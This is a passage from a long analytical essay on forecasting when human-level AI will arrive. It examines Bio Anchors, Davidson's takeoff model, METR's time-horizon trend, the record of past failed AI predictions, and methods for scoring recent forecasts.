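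Replacing the 5% yearly chance of finding a missing idea with 0.59% modestly lowers the earlier estimates of the probability that human-level AI will arrive within five years. The probability falls from 35% to 31% for someone who gives even odds that known methods are enough, and from 22% to 15% for someone who gives that only a 24% chance.

Alexander's landmarks in AI suggested a higher rate of about 4% a year, but they include any large enough advance, whereas a conjecture is a single problem. The rate for one particular idea that AI needs could well fall between the rate for conjectures and 4%, because the search for it has far more people and money than a typical conjecture does.

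AI may also be raising the rate in mathematics. Scientific American reports that LLMs have helped with the Erdős problems, a large collection of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős. They mostly helped by thoroughly searching existing papers, but in at least two cases an LLM produced an original, valid proof with little human input. These problems are niche, and the conjectures in AI Impacts' data are better known and probably harder. But AI Impacts last updated its list in 2020, so its rate is based on mathematicians working without such tools.

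### Which projects people remember

The atomic bomb, Apollo and the Wright brothers' aeroplane are famous because they succeeded, so they are weak evidence of how often ambitious projects succeed. Flyvbjerg makes the same criticism of the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that planners benefit from not knowing how hard a project will be, because they underestimate their ability to solve problems. Hirschman based his argument on 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately emphasised unexpected successes.

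This distortion can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 out of 100 projects finish on time, and that people remember half of those but only 5% of the late ones. They will remember five projects that finished on time and four or five that were late, and conclude that about half of all projects finish on time.

Sceptics can choose their examples just as selectively. The Sydney Opera House, which Buehler and colleagues mention, was due to open in 1963 but opened in 1973, and it is famous partly because it was late. Someone who cites only the opera house and fusion will expect projects to run a decade late.

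Both lists also leave out projects that nobody finished. The averages for dams do too, because an unfinished dam has no final schedule overrun.

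## Testing the calculation behind the date

Many forecasts of human-level AI reach their date by division. The forecaster picks a level that AI must reach, works out how far away it is, and divides by the speed of progress. If progress multiplies by a steady factor each year, the formula is:

years to wait = log(level needed ÷ level today) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

A date from such a formula is easier to test than an expert's hunch, because anyone who disagrees can change a number and see how far the date moves. Five checks, in this order, will find most of the weak points:

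1. Find the threshold the forecaster assumed, and the reason for it.
2. Find the growth rate, and the data behind it.
3. Vary both and see how far the date moves.
4. Ask what would make the trend slow down, speed up or stop.
5. Ask whether the quantity measured is the goal, or only something that has risen alongside it.

A forecast can do very well on the second check and still fail the fifth. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated, from what was known about the retina, that a human brain performs about 10 trillion operations per second. He extended a graph of computing power and concluded that in about 2010 supercomputers would reach that speed and AI would match people. Supercomputers reached it in 2008, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), but human-level AI didn't arrive with them. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) reports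 that Moravec had moved his date to 2040 by 1999.

### How Bio Anchors got its date

Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model, estimated how much computation it would take to train a human-level system, whereas Moravec had estimated how much it would take to run one. The model measures computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

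Cotra set the threshold by taking a weighted average of several guesses, the "anchors" of the title. One was the number of calculations that all animal brains had performed over evolution. Others started from the computing power of a human brain and differed in how far ahead an AI would need to plan, from seconds to years.

Critics found these anchors strange, but the highest and lowest roughly cancel out, as Scott Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, points out. Keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes the estimate.

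Cotra projected the growth of effective compute, which is the computation used in training multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. If researchers find a method that needs half as much computation for the same result, effective compute doubles with no added hardware. She expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and her median date was around 2050.

In 2025 John Crox compared these assumptions with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025, which the original forecasters couldn't have seen. Effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year. Alexander puts the model's gap between GPT-3 and AGI at about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing that gap takes 22 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and 12 years if it grows 10.7-fold.

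Most of the error was in algorithms. Cotra expected them to improve by about 30% a year, but the rate in the data was about 200%, a tripling. Her forecast for computation itself was much closer. She forecast 3.6-fold effective growth a year, which, with a 30% gain from algorithms, implies about 2.8-fold growth in computation. Computation actually grew 3.6-fold, which matches her figure for effective growth only by coincidence. The table shows the wait in years from 2020 after correcting one input at a time, for three sizes of gap.

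| Gap to the threshold | As forecast (3.6-fold a year) | Only computation corrected (4.7-fold) | Only algorithms corrected (8.3-fold) | Both corrected (10.7-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 orders of magnitude | 16 | 13 | 10 | 9 |
| 12 orders of magnitude | 22 | 18 | 13 | 12 |
| 15 orders of magnitude | 27 | 22 | 16 | 15 |

At Cotra's growth rate, a 1,000-fold error in the threshold moves the date by a little over five years, while the error about algorithms moved it by more than eight. The critics who concentrated on the anchors were mostly arguing about the threshold, which was the less important input.

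### Why varying the inputs didn't catch the error

Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. Her main source was a study in which researchers retrained six image-recognition systems dating from 2012 to 2019. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet, the 2012 system, with about 44 times less computation, so the amount needed had halved about every 16 months.

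She then assumed slower progress than that, because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like AlexNet's but couldn't yet measure progress towards a system that didn't exist. Later research suggested she should have assumed faster progress than on AlexNet's test, because matching AlexNet was by then an easy task with few gains left to find, and algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier.

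The third check works only if the range a forecaster tries includes the true value. Cotra also had a colleague's summary of an older study of six other fields, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 13 to 36 months. With those two extremes, the calculation gives a wait of 17 to 22 years. Epoch AI later measured a rate equivalent to halving in under eight months. So a careful reader in 2020 could have tried every published figure and still missed the right answer by about five years.

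Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, made the most useful criticism. He said that Cotra's model was overconfident because she had entered core inputs as single values instead of ranges with probabilities attached. Suppose the gap is twelve orders of magnitude. A forecaster who enters only 3.6-fold growth a year will conclude that arrival within 14 years is impossible. If she instead gives a 25% chance to growth of at least 8.3-fold a year, her chance of arrival within 14 years is at least 25%. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of arrival by the date that Alexander considers the current median. Hobbhahn also guessed correctly that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed, though he had two more years of data.

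The data contradict an input to the model, but AGI has not arrived, so nobody can yet say that its median of 2050 was wrong. Alexander writes that the model's forecast was wrong, but he is comparing it with what people now expect, which could also be wrong.

### Davidson's model and the 2030 date

In 2023, Tom Davidson, who had also built the semi-informative priors, extended Bio Anchors with two kinds of feedback. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected impressive demonstrations to persuade investors to pay for bigger training runs, and AI to speed up AI research directly. His model splits research into many tasks, and AI takes over more of them as effective compute grows. By Alexander's account, these additions moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

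Crox then reran Davidson's model with newer numbers. He started from 2040, which he gives as Davidson's date for full automation of the economy, and got 2030. Epoch AI's faster growth figures alone moved the date to late 2034, so they account for only part of the change, although Alexander attributes it to them.

The rest came from a lower threshold for full automation. Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, that implies full automation needs nearly 10,000 times less effective compute than Davidson had assumed. Crox conceded that the 2.5% was hard to ground in data. His scenarios ran from 2026 to 2035.

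The revised growth rate deserves more trust than the revised threshold because it comes from five years of measurements, while the threshold relies on one person's impression of what the models could do and Davidson's estimate of how much harder the remaining tasks are. Accepting only the new growth rate gives a date of 2034.

### What the critics of Bio Anchors got right

Yudkowsky argued in 2021 that the timing of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI needs given that knowledge. Forecasters can estimate the first by extending a graph. The second is much harder to quantify, and he thought they knew almost nothing about the third. In his view, ignorance of any one of them was enough to invalidate the predicted date.

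Yudkowsky's second factor is where Bio Anchors went wrong, which counts in his favour. But he also expected a fundamentally new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and according to Alexander, none has appeared. Yudkowsky expected AGI before the 2050s because he thought either the existing approach would succeed quickly or people would find a better one first. That reasoning looks good so far. His objection about the third factor remains unresolved, because we can't know how much computation an AGI needs until someone builds one.

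The blogger Nostalgebraist called Cotra's whole model a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law would continue. That was the wrong part to criticize, since her forecasts of price and spending held up fairly well. He was right to add, almost as an aside, that readers shouldn't put much trust in her figure for algorithmic progress, because it rested on one paper about image classifiers. This didn't show whether the true figure was higher or lower, so in 2020 it justified a wider range of dates, not a later one.

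### What would break the trend

Armstrong and colleagues warn that varying a model's inputs tests its robustness more than its accuracy. A trend that nobody can explain needs their other test, which is whether the trend would still have held if history had gone slightly differently.

Besides Moore's law, they try it on a model by the economist Robin Hanson. He treats the growth of the human brain, hunting, farming and industry as a series of revolutions whose timing predicts the next one, probably brought about by AI. But the timing could easily have been different. A harsher climate might have confined early humans to a few regions, and Europe might have had little coal, which would have delayed the industrial revolution. The ancient Greeks might even have started one. If the dates were partly accidents, a pattern in them is weak evidence about the next date. Hanson could reply that history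 was less flexible than it looks, so the test doesn't refute his model, but it shows that he and his critics need to argue about how easily the dates could have changed.

Some components of effective compute do better on this test than others. The falling price of computation probably passes, as Moore's law does. Spending does less well, because it depends on the confidence of a few companies and their investors, and a financial crisis or a disappointing product could have reduced it. Spending also can't grow at recent rates for long. If the cost of the largest training run rises 2.5-fold a year, it goes from $1 billion to about $98 billion in five years.

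Trends can also break upwards. Alexander counts two clear breaks in AI trends so far: the size of training runs began to grow faster around 2010, and the length of task that AI can complete began to grow faster around 2024. Anyone who extended the earlier trend in either case predicted dates that were too late.

### METR's time horizon

Forecasters now rely heavily on that second measure, which comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays skilled professionals to do most of its more than one hundred tasks, and uses the average time of those who succeed as a task's length. It then runs an AI model on each task six times and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to task length. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A two-hour horizon therefore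 measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model works on them. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A working month is about 167 hours, or 3.4 doublings from 16 hours. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024 onwards and every 196 days over the full series since 2019. Reaching a one-month horizon would therefore take about 300 days at the first rate and 660 at the second. The next table extends both rates from March 2026 and adds longer thresholds that a forecaster might choose instead.

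| Threshold | Doublings from 16 hours | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month | 3.4 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| One working year | 7.0 | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Three working years | 8.6 | April 2028 | October 2030 |

The gap here is only a few doublings, so the choice of threshold matters about as much as the growth rate, which mattered most in Bio Anchors because the gap there was so wide. METR's data can't settle that choice. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team, which wrote *AI 2027*, guessed that AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to seriously speed up its own development, and that this might be a very different number on METR's scale.

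*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents new results that METR published in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months. Going from 16 hours in March to 40 in September would be a doubling about every 140 days, which is between the two rates in the table. That comparison is rough because 16 hours was a minimum and METR had changed the tasks in between.

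### The ceiling and the success rate

To measure a model, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. By early 2026, METR had nearly run out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind its original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR later labelled every value above 16 hours unreliable. The November update added much longer tasks.

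METR's estimates near the ceiling were very uncertain. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, as Timothy Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The top of that range is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, more than the number of doublings between 16 hours and a working month. The trend is more reliable than any one point on it because it uses many models, but it also changed when METR revised its tasks in January 2026. The estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131.

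The 50% success rate is a convention, and a stricter one gives later dates. At 80%, Mythos Preview's horizon was about 4 hours, two doublings below its 50% horizon. Requiring 80% reliability on month-long tasks therefore moves the date back six months at the faster rate and about 13 months at the slower one. METR expects a similar trend at 99% but doesn't report a horizon for it, because that would need many more tasks, and very short ones.

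A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the model's odds on a single task can be much better or worse. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knows which tasks are in the first group can rely on the model for them much more than a 50% rate suggests.

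### Whether the doubling time will hold

METR fits an exponential curve because it matched the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date). It rejects an S-shaped curve, which would level off, because it has seen no slowdown. That is a good reason to describe the past with an exponential but a weaker reason to expect the trend to continue, because the first half of an S-shaped curve also looks exponential and, as METR says, small differences in the data would put the levelling-off point in very different places.

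The best recent evidence of an upward break comes from METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the cause. Its best guess, according to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, was that about 80% of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, which is the feedback that Davidson had modelled.

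If time horizons also began to double 1.9 times as fast, the 300 days until they reach a working month would shrink to about 160. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found convincing, so outsiders have to take the 80% largely on trust. The doubling time in METR's November update, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is no shorter than the 89 days it reported in January. The public measurements don't yet show an acceleration, but they can't rule one out because Anthropic hasn't released its best models.

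Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some of the evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year" and that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The word "naively" is important because the extrapolation assumes that test scores reflect general ability.

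### From METR's tasks to human-level AI

The fifth check covers that assumption, which is the weakest part of any AGI date based on time horizons. METR itself gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do everyone's job. The task times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than an experienced employee. The tasks are nearly all in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that can't be scored automatically.

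In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds, citing METR's own paper, that the tasks involve no other agents, that few require careful use of a limited resource, and that very few punish mistakes. He goes too far in concluding that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, and it would be odd if a system's ability to do a week of programming carried no information about its ability to do other work. *The latest AI scaling graph*, a 2025 critique, objects to measuring difficulty by human time at all. METR's partial answer is that it counts only coherent tasks, so a thousand one-hour problems in a row is still a one-hour task.

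The November update tested the weak point by adding work that depends on judgement. In one exercise, AI models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A plausible reason is that the reinforcement learning behind the gains in coding and mathematics is harder to apply where nobody can quickly check an answer.

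Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's trend with records of real work inside two AI companies. The records showed that AI could handle tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success, after Naam had raised OpenAI's figure to allow for badly specified tasks and faulty tools. The extrapolations gave task lengths 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's.

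A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the factor stays the same, real work lags the chart by 15 months at the faster rate, or by a little under three years at the slower one, so the trend is still useful for forecasting. Naam says that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's figure rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. If he is right, a fixed delay won't correct the dates. But four months is a short period, and staff may hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold down the measured success rate.

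METR has also tried a measure closer to useful research. It compares what people and AI agents must spend to get the same improvement, and finds the budget at which they break even. Below that budget, AI is cheaper. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had break-even budgets from $0 to $3,300, and the two best, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, improved the speed by about 1% and 1.5%. The trial covered only one task, the human cost is uncertain, and newer models may do better. Still, a forecast of automated research could extrapolate from break-even budgets with fewer assumptions than from time horizons.

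Likelihood ratios show how much the missing step weakens the evidence. Suppose a reader thinks METR's horizon has a 90% chance of reaching a working month by early 2028 if human-level AI will arrive by the end of 2030, and a 45% chance if it won't. Both numbers are invented, but the second can't be very low, because the horizon could easily reach a month while judgement, continual learning and physical work remain unsolved. A month-long horizon by early 2028 would then have a likelihood ratio of 2, which would raise the computation-based starting probability from 4.4% to about 8%. The reader would still need other evidence with a ratio of about 11 to reach even odds.

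## What failed AI predictions of the past show

Many predictions of human-level AI have failed, but the record is smaller and more mixed than people who distrust early dates suggest. They often skip the calculation and argue that researchers have been promising since the 1950s that such AI is about 20 years away, and it has never arrived.

### Ninety-five predictions

Many claims about past AI predictions go back to one collection. Researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, searched for predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 and found 257. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that predicted when human-level AI would arrive.

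Armstrong reduced each prediction to one date. If a forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if they gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He had to judge whether phrases like "within thirty years" meant a range or a deadline.

The predicted dates varied widely, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100. Some of that spread is because the predictions were made over six decades. For example, a prediction of "in 20 years" made in 1960 gives a date 50 years earlier than the same prediction made in 2010.

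Of the 95 predictions, 34 placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. That is the main evidence for the saying that AI is always 20 years away, though nearly two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joke that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. The data didn't support it, since only 12 of 55 predictors named a date within five years of their own expected death.

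Fifteen of the predictions had failed by 2012, and their waiting times looked much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that newer predictions shared the old errors. This is weak evidence, because a prediction could fail by 2012 only if its date was early enough. Most of the predictions still can't be scored. In a cleaned version of the collection, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, the median date by which people thought AI more likely than not was 2037.

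The earliest predictors seem to have been unusually optimistic. In all six predictions from before 1980, the wait for human-level AI was shorter than the overall median of 30 years. AI Impacts (2015) says this would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

### The misread column

The best-known finding of Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made much the same predictions. Grace (2016) showed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that this finding came from a misread spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala both agreed.

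The spreadsheet had a column for how each predictor had arrived at a date, but none for whether the predictor was an expert. In the method column, 62 entries read "expert authority", exactly the number of experts in the study. That label apparently covered both experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. Experts who had used a model or an argument were counted as "non-experts". Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, appeared in both groups.

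Armstrong then added a new comparison to Grace's post, sorting the predictors by what they did.

| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

He called the data "incredibly sparse", but the groups clearly differ. "Always 20 years away" fairly describes about half the AGI researchers and futurists, but it fits other AI researchers poorly. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* found that AGI researchers were more optimistic than other AI researchers by anything from five years to at least sixty, depending on whether it compared the earliest or the latest dates in each group. One likely reason is that people who think AGI is near are more likely to work on it.

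The correction removes a reason for thinking that expertise makes no difference, but it doesn't show that experts are accurate. Armstrong and Sotala had another reason to doubt the experts, and it still stands. Experts tend to judge well when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right, and nobody can do that with the arrival of human-level AI.

Ten years later, the withdrawn finding is still being cited. In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues quote the conclusion that expert forecasts were "indistinguishable from non-expert predictions and past failed predictions", but don't mention the correction in that passage.

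### What a careful reader could have known

In 1955, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop at Dartmouth College that is usually credited with introducing the term "artificial intelligence". They thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language, form abstractions or improve themselves.

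Armstrong and colleagues call the proposal wildly inaccurate but think it would have seemed the most reliable estimate available at the time. Its organisers included people who had designed computers and founded information theory, and they had a long record of turning hard problems into workable models. Computers were already doing calculations that otherwise only highly skilled people could do. Nobody had yet learned that tasks people find easy, such as understanding a sentence, could be much harder for a machine.

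One warning sign was how little memory computers had. The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about nine kilobytes. Anyone who expected a computer like that to think had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary. That assumption wasn't obviously false in 1955, but having to rely on it was a good reason to be less sure. The Dartmouth proposal is also a poor example of a failed timeline, because it gave no date for human-level AI.

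Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, did give dates. In 1957 he said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. In 1960 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do".

Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early predictions to their original sources for Open Philanthropy, thinks people exaggerate the hype in that second remark. Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in work such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people can have a comparative advantage even in work that machines do better, if the machines' lead is larger in other work. So the context softens Simon's forecast about employment more than his forecast about what machines could do, which had failed by 1980.

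Other scientists were more cautious. At a 1961 panel discussion, Minsky said it was possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with more memory could match human intelligence in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than a 704. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs and said he was no expert on computers, asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it. Shannon told the same panel that computers were poor at pattern recognition, judgement and insight. He thought these might need a different kind of machine, in which no component had a simple job of its own.

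The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most detailed criticism in a 1965 report for RAND that compared AI to alchemy. He described a cycle in which early success led to grand claims, then to unexpected difficulties and disappointment. He argued that computers would have trouble with ambiguous language, context, and the unconscious processes people use to recognise objects.

Muehlhauser agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that Dreyfus was largely right, and for the right reasons. Dreyfus went too far in suggesting that computers might be close to their limits and that nobody could work directly towards building intelligent machines. Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often used "digital computer" to mean a computer programmed with the methods of the day. His argument held up well as a criticism of those methods, but badly as a claim about computers in general.

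Later analysts disagree about whether a reader in 1965 should have believed Dreyfus. Armstrong and colleagues think it was reasonable to find him implausible, since he was an outsider contradicting the people who had built the field. Muehlhauser guesses that he might have been swept up in the optimism himself after less than 15 hours of study, mostly spent talking to optimists, but would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. He admits that hindsight may bias this guess. But the arguments for doubt were in print, and anyone who judged by credentials alone had less reason to read them.

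### When the hype peaked

Muehlhauser puts the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973, but opinion was divided even then. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The last group's forecast could not be judged too early until after 2022.

Some optimists soon revised their forecasts. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would reach human level and start improving themselves by about 1978. In 1970 he gave a date 16 years later than his first, expecting a machine far beyond human intelligence in about 1994, give or take ten years.

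One of the most famous quotations from this period may be false. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it. The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had worked with the reporter said the reporter described robot demonstrations that never took place.

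By the mid-1970s most researchers had realised how hard the problem was. A second wave of excitement came in the early 1980s, but Muehlhauser thinks it was mainly about expert systems, programs that imitated specialists' decisions in narrow commercial tasks. Researchers introduced the phrase "AI winter" in 1984, near the height of this boom, to warn against inflated expectations. MIRI's search found only three individual predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, which contradicts the claim that the field has promised it continuously since the 1950s.

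The collection may also reflect the views of a few social circles more than those of AI researchers. Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 predictions in the cleaned version came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews one person conducted in 2011 and 2012. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in the collection.

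### Grading Kurzweil

The inventor Ray Kurzweil is one of the few forecasters who have made many checkable predictions. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong and colleagues split his description into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order, counting a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011.

The volunteers made 531 judgements of Kurzweil's predictions. They rated the prediction true or weakly true in 42% of cases and false or weakly false in 46%, and couldn't classify it in the rest. Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 (94%) in one count and 127 out of 147 (86%) in another.

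Armstrong and colleagues consider 42% impressive because many of the predictions were specific. We can't be sure without knowing how likely each one looked in 1999. They conclude that Kurzweil's model, which extends exponential trends in computing, deserves more trust than his personal judgement. The record covers ten-year predictions about consumer technology and computing, so it only modestly supports his date for human-level AI. The gap between his scores and the volunteers' is a good reason to want outside graders for forecasters who grade their own predictions, such as the State of AI Report's team.

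### "They were wrong before"

Past failures can help a reader judge how much weight to give a group's forecasts. If its members have often predicted human-level AI by near dates that passed without it, they evidently name near dates even when those dates are wrong. This moves the likelihood ratio of their testimony towards 1, which makes it weaker evidence.

Suppose a reader starts at 10% and gives a laboratory head's forecast a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the probability to 25%. If the reader cuts the ratio to 1.2 after studying the record, the probability falls to about 12%. It would fall below 10% only if laboratory heads were more likely to name a near date when it was wrong than when it was right. Past failures can't establish this, because there are no correct forecasts of human-level AI yet to compare them with.

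The failures also don't show that human-level AI is far off. Since it hasn't arrived yet, every forecast of a date that has already passed was wrong, and that would be true whether it arrives in 2028 or 2128. The seventy years without human-level AI are evidence, but a starting probability like Davidson's already includes them, and the number of people who predicted otherwise doesn't change how much those years count.

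Past failures matter more for a new forecast that rests on the same grounds. Many early researchers believed that chess contained the essence of intelligence, and that a program that mastered it would be most of the way to general intelligence. By 1982 *Fortune* was using the name "first-step fallacy" for the similar mistake of seeing a simple program work and concluding that a truly intelligent one will follow from it. A forecaster today who extrapolates directly from results on programming tests to all intellectual work makes a similar inference, and the history of chess is a fair objection to it.

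The same history is much less informative about METR's trend in task length, because Simon and Minsky had no comparable measurements. Present systems also handle a far wider range of tasks than the programs of the 1960s did, so generalizing from today's tests to other work requires a smaller assumption, though one that still needs an argument. The tendency of AGI research to attract optimists has probably changed least, so the discount for that should stay.

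In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked at forecasts of ten years or more on many subjects and found it difficult to learn much from them, partly because so many were too vague to score.

### Predictions that AI could not do something

Sceptics have been wrong too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that computers could not translate between languages because translation requires intuition. According to Muehlhauser, he also seemed to argue that machine learning was impossible, while admitting that some programs had already learned to play games. Armstrong and colleagues noted that by 2014 computers could translate most passages understandably and beat everyone at chess.

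Forecasts of when AI would gain a particular skill have been both too early and too late. A table in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares such forecasts with what happened. AI could write simple sorting programs in Python in 2021, five years earlier than forecast, and it answered open-ended factual questions better than an expert in 2022, four years earlier than forecast. But AI was also forecast to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by 2020 and to fold laundry as well as the best humans by 2021, and it had done neither when the table appeared. Most experts were surprised by how fast language models improved in 2022 and 2023, according to the blog Planned Obsolescence.

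Some doubters have admitted they were wrong. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews recalls people he knew who staked their careers on AI becoming enormously important. He thought it was a bad bet, but it succeeded more than he could have imagined.

Comparing the number of failed predictions on each side is of limited use, because a forecast of AI by 1980 is proved wrong once 1980 ends, while a claim that no computer can translate is proved wrong only when a computer does it. The claim that human-level AI is impossible can't be proved wrong until somebody builds it. Sceptics' mistakes about chess and translation count against the particular reasons they gave, such as Taube's claim that computers could never do anything that takes intuition, but they don't show that human-level AI is near. A critic who now says that language models can never have a certain ability should explain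 why the same argument wouldn't also have ruled out translation.

Shannon wrote in 1963 that some forecasts prove too cautious because people tend to extend the past in a straight line, while technology tends to grow exponentially. People also miss sudden breakthroughs, so they predict faster trains and overlook the aeroplane. Even so, he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they came at all.

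## Scoring recent forecasts and company schedules

Forecasts from the past five years are easier to judge than those of the 1960s because many gave a number and a deadline, and some of those deadlines have passed. Several expert panels underestimated how fast AI would improve, while some company leaders overestimated it.

### How to score a record

A fair score starts with a list of every forecast that a person or panel made, collected before looking up what happened. Searching for memorable predictions produces a distorted sample. The AI Forecast Ledger, for example, logs "the loudest public predictions about AI", and only one of its five settled forecasts came true. That result is little evidence of how accurate quieter forecasters are.

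The next step is to copy the forecast's original wording and date. A survey that opened in late 2024 asked what the best AI score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, would be at the end of 2025. The best score was then 2%. While people were still answering, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%, already above the median forecast made before the announcement, according to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. A forecast of 35% therefore predicted a rise of 33 points if it was made before the news, but only 11 if it was made afterwards.

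A forecast's wording matters most when a result comes close to fulfilling it. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster checked a prediction that AI would write, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By the summer, AI agents had found formally checked proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but several people doubted that the agents could explain the work well enough to write the paper. The forecaster called the result ambiguous, which seems right because the prediction required writing a paper, not just solving open questions.

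If the forecasts include probabilities, the usual measure is the Brier score. It counts an event that happened as 1 and one that didn't as 0:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the same survey, in which 421 participants estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise the official risk level of its models in four areas during 2025.

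| Risk area | Median probability of a rise | What OpenAI did | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | Raised it | 0.16 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 30% | Raised it | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | Raised it | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | 40% | Removed the category | Not scored |

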